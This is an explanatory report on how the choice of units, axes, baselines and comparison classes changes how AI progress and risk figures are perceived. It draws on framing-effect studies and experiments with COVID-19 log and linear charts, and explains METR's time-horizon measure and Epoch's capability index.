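# How units, scales, baselines and comparison classes shape judgements of AI progress and AI risk

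## What units, scales, baselines and comparison classes are

Units, scales, baselines and comparison classes are choices that people make when they turn a measurement into a reported figure. These choices affect how large a change looks, and some of them affect which change the figure describes. One test result is enough to show the range of options. Suppose that an AI model answers 90% of the questions on a test correctly and that its successor answers 95%. Five descriptions of the improvement are all correct:

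| What the writer compares | Arithmetic | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by subtraction | 95 − 90 = 5 | up 5 percentage points |
| Accuracy, by division | 95 ÷ 90 = 1.056 | up 5.6% |
| Errors | 10% falls to 5% | errors halved |
| Odds of success | 90 ÷ 10 = 9; 95 ÷ 5 = 19; 19 ÷ 9 = 2.1 | odds 2.1 times as high |
| Log-odds of success | ln 19 − ln 9 = 2.944 − 2.197 | up by 0.75 |

A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so doubling the odds raises the log-odds by 0.69, whatever the model's starting score.

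Which improvements look alike depends on the unit. A model that goes from 90% to 95% gains 5 percentage points, the same as one that goes from 50% to 55%, but the second model's errors fall by only a tenth and its log-odds rise by 0.20. Measured by the proportional drop in errors, the step from 90% to 95% instead matches the step from 98% to 99%, which gains a single point but also halves the errors.

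### The four terms

A unit is the amount that counts as one. Developers usually report the computation used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. A training run that takes a 25-digit number of FLOP comes to less than ten when the unit is a trillion trillion FLOP.

A scale is a rule for assigning numbers to things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The builder of such a scale must choose where to put zero and how far apart to place two models.

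The baseline is the earlier model, control group or condition that someone measures a change against. In a trial of whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory biology, the baseline is the performance of novices who work without it. Researchers call the improvement over that baseline "uplift".

A comparison class is the set of people, systems or events to which someone compares a result. A developer might rank a model's bar exam score among everyone who took the exam or only among those who passed, and the same score would be at a lower percentile in the second group.

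### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced a hierarchy of four types in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Numbers on a nominal scale only label things, like the numbers on players' shirts. Numbers on an ordinal scale also put things in order. In the standard example, a mineral of hardness 8 scratches one of hardness 4, but the numbers don't show how much harder it is. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives a later version of his table, which lists raw test scores as ordinal, along with minerals and street numbers.

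Temperature shows the difference between the two remaining types, interval and ratio scales. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. Ratios, however, change in the conversion. The reading of 20 °C is twice the reading of 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, chosen by convention, and does not mean an absence of heat. A ratio scale has a true zero. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so only its ratio has a physical meaning here. The two temperatures are 293.15 K and 283.15 K, which makes the warmer one about 3.5% higher.

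Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that using the typology to guide statistical software leaves old criticisms unanswered and ignores decades of work in data analysis. The web page *Stevens' levels of measurement* also calls the typology influential but largely unhelpful. The dispute is mostly about whether a scale's type should dictate which statistical method to use. It doesn't affect the arithmetic of temperature, which is all we need to interpret the phrase "twice as capable".

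Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale of capability. Test scores don't provide one. A score of 80 is twice as many correct answers as a score of 40, but it doesn't follow that the model is twice as capable, because even a model that scores zero on a hard test may be able to do easier tasks. In the 90%-to-95% example, the models differ by a factor of 1.06 in accuracy, 2 in error rate and 2.1 in odds. All three ratios are valid, but there is no particular reason to treat any of them as the ratio of capabilities. Log-odds don't provide a ratio scale of capability either, because their zero is at 50% accuracy, which is no more an absence of ability than 0 °C is an absence of heat. Some critics go further and argue that AI capability lacks even an interval scale.

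### Framing effects

The choice of description matters because people can react differently to equivalent descriptions of the same result. The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they gave students at Stanford and in British Columbia a problem about an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Each programme would save 200 people on average, and 72% of the group chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain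 option.

Tversky and Kahneman defined a decision frame as the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies associated with a choice. That conception depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's own norms and habits. Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where which of two mountains looks taller should not change when the viewer moves. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how information is presented when the underlying facts stay the same.

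Few AI figures resemble the outbreak problem, which is a choice between gambles. Most are closer to what psychologists call attribute framing, where a writer describes one property of a thing in either positive or negative terms. The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, gives two standard examples. People rate ground beef higher when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat", and they allot more money to a research team when they read its success rate than when they read the matching failure rate. "90% accuracy" and "10% errors" are another such pair.

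### Restatements and changes of quantity

The definition of a framing effect requires the facts to stay fixed, so it applies only to restatements. A restatement is a second description that a reader can compute from the first without further data. For example, a reader can convert a risk of 5% to 1 in 20, or the reverse.

Changing the control group changes the facts being compared. Suppose that novices with a chatbot complete 60% of the steps in a laboratory procedure, novices with a search engine complete 50%, and novices with no outside help complete 20%. The chatbot group completes three times as many steps as the unaided group, a gain of 40 percentage points, but only 1.2 times as many as the search-engine group, a gain of 10 points. The second comparison can't be calculated from the first, because the search-engine result is a separate measurement. A person can therefore reasonably find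 the first comparison alarming and the second reassuring, since they rest on different facts.

Restating a result can lose information. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, errors have halved, but "errors halved" could also describe a rise from 50% to 75%. An experiment that gives one group both accuracies and another group only "errors halved" therefore varies the amount of information as well as the presentation. If the groups react differently, the presentation may not be the cause.

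### Whether reacting to a restatement is an error

Tversky and Kahneman took framing effects as evidence against the rational models of choice that economists use. That conclusion relies on the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgement, which researchers call description invariance. Sher and McKenzie rejected the principle, at least in this form, and their argument depends on what "equivalent" means.

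Two statements are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty and, as Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing effects and rationality*, twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. Speakers do not choose among such descriptions at random. If the choice depends on what the speaker knows or thinks, it "leaks" information about that to the listener. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, therefore proposed a stricter standard, information equivalence. Two frames meet it only if a listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them.

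The formal argument uses Bayes' rule. Let C be a background condition that matters to the listener, such as a model doing better than most others on a given test. Suppose that speakers are more likely to say "95% accuracy" when C holds than when it does not, and that they say "5% errors" the rest of the time. Then C is more probable after "95% accuracy" than after "5% errors", even though both describe the same test result. As a hypothetical example, suppose C has a prior probability of 50%, and speakers mention accuracy 80% of the time when C holds and 40% of the time when it does not. A listener who hears "95% accuracy" should raise the probability of C to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%, and one who hears "5% errors" should lower it to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%.

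There is good evidence that real speakers behave this way with attribute frames, which McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) review in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie described a research team as either impressive or unimpressive and asked participants to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to report the number of successes if the team had been described as impressive. So a manager who gives a team more money after hearing about its successes is responding to real information.

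Listeners also differ in how well they detect such signals. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,593 participants on sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math". The sentence asserts equality, but its grammar makes boys the standard. Participants who were better at detecting this implication were more likely to judge the group used as the standard naturally more skilled, the opposite of what one would expect if framing effects came from poor comprehension. "The model is as good as a junior analyst" presumably makes the analyst the standard in the same way, though the experiments concerned comparisons between groups of people.

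The defence has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. When an experimenter assigns wordings at random, the choice of wording no longer carries information about the facts, so an inference that helps people in ordinary conversation misleads them in the laboratory. McKenzie and colleagues also do not regard leakage as an established explanation for choices between gambles. In the outbreak problem, both programmes are described in the same frame, and it is unclear how a speaker's preference for talking about lives saved could recommend one programme over the other. For such cases they rely more on the idea that people's preferences are incomplete. If a person's values do not rank two options, choosing one under one wording and the other under another is not a mistake. This argument helps less with questions such as how large a risk is, because some answers are closer to the truth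 than others.

They also asked participants what they thought of responding differently to equivalent descriptions, since Kahneman had claimed that people who show framing effects wish they did not. In one experiment, 45% of participants rated the same ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". When they saw the two descriptions side by side, these participants on average called the different treatment slightly reasonable (6.4 on an 11-point scale with its midpoint at 6). Participants who had rated the beef consistently gave an average of 3.3. This is evidence against Kahneman's claim, but it doesn't show that treating the two descriptions differently is reasonable.

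Leakage can excuse a reader for inferring something more from a figure's wording, but not for getting the figure itself wrong, and there is evidence that some readers do. *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997) reports that participants rating the riskiness of eleven causes of death rated cancer as riskier when it was described as killing 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it was described as killing 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. *How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) attributes such results to ratio bias, the tendency to focus on the numerator of a fraction and neglect the denominator. Leakage could excuse the participants' ratings only if speakers switched to "out of 10,000" when a danger was greater. If anything, writers use large denominators for rare events.

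Bonner and Newell found a similar neglect of time periods. Their 48 students rated causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25 in two sessions about a week apart, one with deaths per day and the other with deaths per year. The average rating was 13.23 for daily figures and 14.53 for yearly ones, and yearly figures produced higher ratings for all eleven causes. The difference is modest, and 18 of the 48 students leaned the other way, so the study supports a tendency rather than a general law. Pandelaere (2011), in *Fooled by numbers*, reports a related effect for warranties stated in months and in years.

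Inference and misreading can produce the same shift in average judgements, but only inference should weaken when readers distrust the speaker. A reader who overlooks a denominator will overlook it whoever wrote the sentence. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers took an estimate in days as more precise than one in years. The effect disappeared when consumers doubted that the communicator was being cooperative, as expected if they were drawing an inference. Both kinds of reader evidently exist, and a difference between two survey groups does not by itself show which kind produced it.

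This report tests these distinctions on eight cases: epidemic charts, charts of the length of task that AI models can complete, benchmark and exam scores, compute figures, job-loss forecasts, the public's estimates of extinction risk, experts' estimates of the same risk, and trials of biological risk. In each case, the alternative figures either restate one quantity or report two different ones, and the meaning of readers' reactions depends on which. Few experiments have shown people the same AI figure in two forms. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, shopping and epidemics, and it applies to AI only to the extent that people treat an unfamiliar benchmark score the way they treat a death rate or a warranty.

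## COVID-19 charts: experiments on log axes and doubling times

In the spring of 2020, newspapers and governments published charts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, some with a linear vertical axis and others with a logarithmic one. Several research groups tested whether the choice mattered by randomly assigning people to see the same data on one axis or the other. These experiments come first among the eight cases because only the presentation differs, and anyone can redraw either chart from the other without new data. People who chart AI progress face the same choice, since many of the quantities they plot have grown exponentially.

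### The same growth on two axes

A quantity that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor in every period. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis but equal multiples on a log axis, so a log axis puts 100 as far from 1,000 as 1,000 is from 10,000. The table shows a count that starts at 100 and doubles ten times, on a chart just tall enough to fit it.

| Doublings so far | Count | Height on a linear axis from 0 | Height on a log axis from 100 |
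|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 6.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 25,600 | 25% | 80% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 100% | 100% |

On the linear axis, the first six doublings take up the bottom sixteenth of the chart and the last one takes up the top half. On the log axis, every doubling adds a tenth of the height, so the series is a straight line.

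The axes also differ in how they show a slowdown. Suppose the count grows by only 50% in the eleventh period. It gains 51,200, as much as in the tenth, so the line on the linear axis stays equally steep. On the log axis, the eleventh step is only 58% as tall as the tenth, so the line becomes less steep. Readers can see that growth is slowing sooner on the log axis, but only the linear axis directly shows how many people were added.

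People reading charts with either axis are prone to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast exponential processes unfold. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, gave online participants around the world several weeks of real COVID-19 case counts and asked them to predict later ones. Their predictions tended to be too low. The bias was larger in countries at a later stage of the outbreak, so living through more of the growth apparently did not reduce it.

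Some of the experiments favour the linear axis, some favour the log axis, and one found no effect. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what participants had to do, which was to read something off the chart, extrapolate it, or say how worried they were and what governments should do.

### Reading the chart

People read simple information much more accurately from a linear axis than from a log axis. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed 2,074 US residents the country's cumulative COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a log axis. One question was whether deaths had increased more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April. In the raw results, which they gave in a post for a London School of Economics blog, 84% of the linear group answered correctly,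 against 41% of the log group. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

A similar question about an invented infection produced an even wider gap. Romano and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the log group answered correctly. Random guessing would do far better than 10%, so most of the log group must have made the same mistake, which information leakage does not explain. They presumably compared heights as they would on a linear axis. On a log axis, that comparison identifies the period with the larger percentage rise, not the one with more new cases.

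Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found the same thing with 95 students at two universities in Vilnius, half studying foreign languages and half computer science. The students saw invented daily case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. One question was about a point halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000 on the log axis. That point is the square root of 100 × 1,000, or about 316, so the correct option was 300. In the log group, 42% chose it, while many picked 500, roughly the midpoint on a linear axis. In the linear group, 86% answered correctly. The linear group also did better at saying in which of two periods the daily count rose more (95% against 42% in the log group) and whether the gap between two countries was widening (93% against 54%).

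Mathematical education made no significant difference at first, but it did affect how much the students learned from two slides explaining how to read their chart. On the midpoint question, computer science students with the log axis went from 35% correct to 89%, but language students only from 50% to 58%. Everyone answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group repeated them without seeing the slides. Some of the gain may have come from paying closer attention, as Melnik-Leroy and colleagues note.

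These questions may have been unfair to the log axis. A reader of the London School of Economics post objected that the comprehension questions all tested much the same skill, which was judging change over about a week, and that the log chart had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. Romano and colleagues replied that they could not rule out a better result for the log axis with other questions or another chart.

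Evidence is mixed on whether log axes help people compare growth rates, although they should in principle, because the fastest-growing series has the steepest line. Ryan and Evers, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, asked online workers to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double. Among the 384 who passed an attention check, accuracy did not differ significantly between log and linear axes. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024), in *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, used a more sensitive test, in which participants had to find the one chart in a line-up that differed from the rest. A summary by the Graphics Group @ ISU (2021) reports that both axes worked when the curves differed greatly, but that the log axis made slight differences in curvature easier to detect, except when a curved series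 was placed among nearly straight ones. This suggests that a curve is much easier to find among lines than a line is among curves.

### Extrapolating the curve

The best evidence for the log axis comes from forecasting. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of outbreaks of invented viruses and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000, with average daily growth between 31% and 38%. Each volunteer saw 20 charts, covering every combination of five growth rates, a linear or log axis, and an axis range ending at 1,000 or 10,000 cases. The taller range imitated a chart that also has to fit a country with a more advanced outbreak.

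People underestimated most when the axis was linear and ran to 10,000, which squeezes the early growth of the smaller outbreak against the bottom. With a log axis, the range made no difference. Forecasts from log charts were close to correct at 31% growth and better than those from linear charts at 34%. At the three higher rates, they were clearly better only than forecasts from linear charts with the taller range. Hutzler and colleagues had explained log scales to the volunteers beforehand, so the results apply to people who have just been reminded how log scales work.

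When the Vilnius students had to decide whether Czech cases would go on to grow like Spain's or like Finland's, 96% of the log group chose correctly, against 60% of the linear group. On a log axis, this only requires comparing slopes. When they had to predict a number for day 10, the linear group guessed too low and the log group too high (the correct answer was 640). Melnik-Leroy and colleagues consider an overestimate the better error in an epidemic, but that is a judgement about the consequences of errors and doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

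In the American experiment, participants who saw the linear axis made better forecasts. Participants predicted total US deaths one week ahead. The actual toll was 54,256, while the average prediction was 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the log group. Romano and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within the 95% interval of a standard statistical forecast, roughly 49,200 to 62,600. They estimated by regression that about 41% of the linear group and 30% of the log group made accurate predictions. Both groups' averages were too high, whereas exponential growth bias would lead us to expect them to be too low.

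The results probably disagree partly because the underlying series were different. The viruses in Hutzler and colleagues' experiment kept spreading quickly under a rule that the experimenters had set. Recorded US deaths rose by only 39%, from 39,014, in the week that participants had to forecast. If people extend the line they see more or less straight, they will do well on a log axis when the growth rate holds and overshoot when it falls. On a linear axis, they will undershoot when the growth rate holds and come closer when growth has slowed to a roughly constant number per day. The better axis for forecasting would then depend on whether growth slows after the charted period.

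Ryan and Evers's results do not entirely fit that account. They asked for predictions one, three, five and ten days ahead, first from real data on four countries (266 participants) and then from data on an invented country whose cases followed an exact exponential function (403 participants). With the real data, the log axis made overestimates more common, at least for the nearest days. With the invented country, it made them less common, although the log axis should have helped most with such steady growth. Most predictions were too low on either axis, 77% in the first study and 72% in the second.

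Ryan and Evers report larger average errors with the log axis in both studies, but their preregistered tests, which they specified before collecting the data, showed no significant difference. They argue that those tests had too little statistical power and left obvious outliers in the data. That may be right, but an analysis chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence than a preregistered one.

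### Worry and support for policy

Romano and colleagues' paper offers weaker evidence for effects on attitudes and policy preferences than for effects on understanding, though its title mentions all three. In the simplest comparison between the groups, people who saw the linear axis were somewhat more worried about the health crisis, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The groups did not detectably differ in support for closing non-essential businesses, how long they wanted them closed, willingness to wear masks or support for a tax to pay for masks.

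Differences in policy views appeared only after Romano and colleagues added control variables. The linear group then wanted businesses to reopen about 15 days later, yet supported closing them less strongly. It was also less inclined to wear masks and more willing to pay the tax. But the controls included participants' answers to the comprehension and forecasting questions, which the axis had affected. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, and adjusting for those answers can undo that. For example, looking only at participants who answered the hypothetical question correctly means comparing nearly all of the linear group with an unusual tenth of the log group, so any difference in their policy views could come from the kind of people being compared.

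The simple comparison agrees with a Canadian experiment that found almost no effect from the choice of axis. For *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (2020), Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 people between 3 and 5 April 2020. A third saw Canada's cumulative cases on a linear axis, a third on a log axis, and a third saw no chart. All three groups gave nearly the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work.

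Seeing any chart made no difference in Canada, so the result is weak evidence about axes in particular. Support for staying at home was already 10 out of 10 for 54% of respondents, which left little room for a chart to raise it. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had either formed firm opinions or already seen many charts with both kinds of axis. They could not tell which, and they warn against assuming that the null result holds elsewhere.

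Ryan and Evers did find effects on attitudes, and these did not depend on adjusting for comprehension. In a study with 891 participants, those who saw log charts rated the growth of cases, the danger, the need for government action and the need for individual effort lower than those who saw linear charts. The same pattern appeared in a smaller study of 265 people, for which Ryan and Evers report the average ratings on seven-point scales:

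| Judgement | Linear axis | Log axis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast cases are growing | 5.30 | 4.48 | 0.82 |
| How dangerous the virus is | 5.85 | 5.67 | 0.18 |
| Need for a strict government response | 5.42 | 5.16 | 0.26 |

The effect was largest for the judgement closest to the chart and much smaller for judgements of danger and policy. In this smaller study, the axis had no effect on whether people said they would wear masks or keep their distance. The larger study found an effect on both, but it asked whether people would do more or less than they were already doing. Ryan and Evers think the larger study's wording is more sensitive. If so, the Canadian survey may have missed a small effect because it asked about overall support for a policy that most people already backed.

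The most obvious reason a log chart would be less alarming is its flatter line, and another of Ryan and Evers' experiments offers some support for this. Participants rated growth and danger lower for countries whose log charts had begun to level off than for countries whose log charts were still nearly straight. But the countries with levelling charts did have their outbreaks under better control, so the lower ratings partly reflected a real difference.

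Numerical forecasts do not seem to explain the effect. Romano and colleagues' log group predicted more deaths than the linear group but was, if anything, less worried. The researchers suggest that the higher numbers at the top of the log axis raised the forecasts, while the flattening curve made the epidemic look nearly over, but they could not test this with their data.

Ryan and Evers showed some participants a video of 1 minute 45 seconds explaining linear and log charts, and others a video about painting. After the explanation, the log chart still produced lower ratings of growth and danger than the linear chart, but the gap was smaller than with the painting video.

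### Growth rates and doubling times

People can also describe exponential growth without a chart, as a percentage increase per period or as the equivalent doubling time. A quantity that grows at a rate r per day doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r) days, which is 8.0 days for growth of 9% a day and 3.0 days for 26%.

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) compared growth rates with doubling times in an experiment on 459 students at Swiss universities. They ran it in late March 2020, when schools and non-essential shops were closed. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and asked participants not to use calculators. The scenario was a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. About half of the students estimated the number of cases 30 days later, some from growth rates and some from doubling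 times. These students also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the spread from a faster rate to a slower one.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rate given | Median answer, doubling time given | Share answering too low (rate; doubling time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65%; 41% |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90%; 67% |
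| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94%; 87% |

Doubling times probably help because they make the arithmetic easier. A number that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, and someone who knows that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand can get from 974 to nearly a million. At the slower rate there are 3.75 doublings, and rounding up to four gives 15,584, close to the median answer of 15,000. There is no comparable shortcut for raising 1.26 or 1.09 to the 30th power.

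People who were given growth rates answered more as if growth were linear. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, which analyses part of the same data, describes a model by the economists Levy and Tasoff that treats a person's belief as a weighted average of exponential and linear growth. With starting value κ and growth rate ρ, the believed value after t days is

b(t) = α κ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − α) κ(1 + ρt).

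A person with α = 1 is accurate, and a person with α = 0 expects the same number of new cases every day. At 26% a day, linear growth from 974 cases would produce 974 × (1 + 0.26 × 30), or about 8,600 cases, after 30 days. The median answer of 15,000 corresponds to an α below 0.01. At 9% a day, linear growth would produce about 3,600 cases, and the median answer of 5,000 corresponds to an α of about 0.15. No single value of α fits both medians, which suggests that the bias is not a fixed trait that one number could correct for.

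Knowing about the bias did little to protect people from it. Of the students who received growth rates, 83% thought that most other participants had underestimated the answer to the faster-growth question, but 90% had done so themselves. Schonger and Sele found that people did even worse on the question about slowing the spread, underestimating the number of cases avoided by more than their answers to the two separate growth questions would predict, whichever form they saw.

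The remaining students answered in days instead of cases. They estimated how long the country would take to reach 1 million infections and how much time it would gain by slowing the spread. The correct gain is about 50 days. The median answer was 60 days among students given growth rates and exactly 50 among those given doubling times. Schonger and Sele conclude that doubling times combined with questions about time produce the fewest biased answers. But they count only underestimates of the benefit as bias, so a large overestimate counts as unbiased. Also, a reader who knows only that a policy gains 50 days can't tell how many infections it prevents in a month.

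### From infections to AI capability

The same reading errors should occur with AI charts, because they come from the log axis rather than the subject. The midpoint between 1 hour and 10 hours on a log axis is a little over 3 hours, and someone who reads it as 5 or 6 hours makes the same mistake as the Vilnius students. Doubling times should also help readers project an AI trend, for the same arithmetic reason that they helped the Swiss students. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, already reports its trend as a doubling time.

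The findings on attitudes are harder to transfer to AI. Equal distances on a linear chart of deaths stand for equal numbers of people, so it is reasonable to judge the scale of the harm from that chart. AI capability has no such unit. We can count the minutes that a task takes a person, but it doesn't follow that going from 1 hour to 2 is as large a gain in ability as going from 10 hours to 11, or from 10 to 20. If a log chart of task lengths leaves people calmer than a linear one, we have no equivalent of a death toll for judging which reaction is closer to the truth. For an index whose zero is arbitrary, a log axis has no fixed meaning, because adding 100 points to every score would change which steps count as equal multiples.

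The readers also differ. Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students judging a disease that dominated the news. People who have seen few AI charts and hold weaker opinions might be easier to sway than the Canadians were. Specialists who follow AI progress have more practice with log axes, but technical training alone doesn't guarantee that people read them well. Before instruction, the computer science students read the log chart no better than the language students did, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which professional ecologists also interpreted linear axes more accurately than log axes.

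Forecasts from AI charts are also harder to check. Romano and colleagues could compare their participants' predictions with the actual death toll a week later, and Hutzler and colleagues knew the right answers because they had written the growth functions. A straight line on a log chart of AI progress is just as easy to extend, but people usually disagree about whether the trend will continue at the same rate.

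## METR's time-horizon chart and Epoch's capability index

Two widely used charts of AI progress give very different impressions of its pace. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, has grown exponentially, so its curve gets steeper on a linear axis. Epoch AI's capability index has risen in a roughly straight line. Both charts are based on models' test results, and the curves look different largely because their units differ.

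### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Computing it requires knowing how long each task takes a person. METR's suite, as revised in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that range from about one second to more than 20 hours. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. One of the paper's main authors estimates, in clarifications that METR published in January 2026, that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer. When no human attempt at a task has succeeded, a METR researcher estimates its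 length.

Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results with the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the predicted probability that the AI model succeeds. For each AI model, the fit estimates the horizon h, which is the task length at which p is 50%, and the slope β, which determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

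The formula gives odds of success of (h ÷ t)^β, so the odds are even when a task's length equals the horizon, and each doubling of that length divides them by 2^β.

The horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve, and a model may complete some longer tasks and fail some shorter ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the figures, at one point describes them as based on the longest task a model can complete, which is less precise than the method it then sets out. A model's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon may also be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

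### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50%, the term in brackets is 1 and the horizon is h. At 80%, the term is 1/4, and the slope determines how much shorter the task has to be. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% on the same suite. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. Going the other way, a task must be almost 11 times shorter before the odds improve from even to four to one. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

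| Success rate | Odds of success | Horizon implied for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 7 seconds |

The top and bottom rows are unreliable. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR says in its clarifications that a 99% horizon can't be fitted without a much larger benchmark, with around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. A few broken tasks would spoil the result.

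The 80% horizon depends on both the 50% horizon and β, the slope of the fitted curve. A model with the same 50% horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 72 minutes instead of 27. The two horizons can even move in opposite directions. Because METR fits one slope to the whole curve, better results on the hardest tasks can flatten it, raising the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon.

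There is also a dispute about what an 80% horizon should mean. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on a forum, points out that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. The horizon could therefore be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random. The second is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For one recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, the first definition gave about 110 minutes and the second about 5. METR's own figure, by then 42 minutes, was between them.

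METR researchers replied that their method is closer to the second definition, and the reanalysis's author withdrew the claim that METR's method matched the first. But a statistician who works with METR had also built a model using the second definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. The choice of definition therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from how each analyst treats uncertainty about how long tasks take humans.

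### One record on three axes

Three successive models show how much the axis matters. One forum commenter estimated that OpenAI's o3 scored about 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. The table lists those scores beside METR's estimated time horizons for the models on its original task suite.

| Model | Score on the tasks | 50% horizon | Doublings of the horizon since o3 |
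|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 94 minutes | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 138 minutes | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes | 1.62 |

A bar chart of the scores would show three bars of similar height, and a sceptic could describe the whole period as a gain of 9 percentage points. If the chart showed the horizons instead, the last bar would be three times as tall as the first. On a log axis, that tripling appears as a rise of about one and a half doublings.

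Switching from a linear to a log axis only changes how the horizons are displayed. Converting scores to horizons also requires data on how long the tasks take humans, but in practice it adds little information about the models. METR gives every model the same tasks, so a model's overall score nearly determines its fitted horizon, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of score. However, METR could raise all the scores by adding easy tasks. This would change the horizons much less, because the formula accounts for task length.

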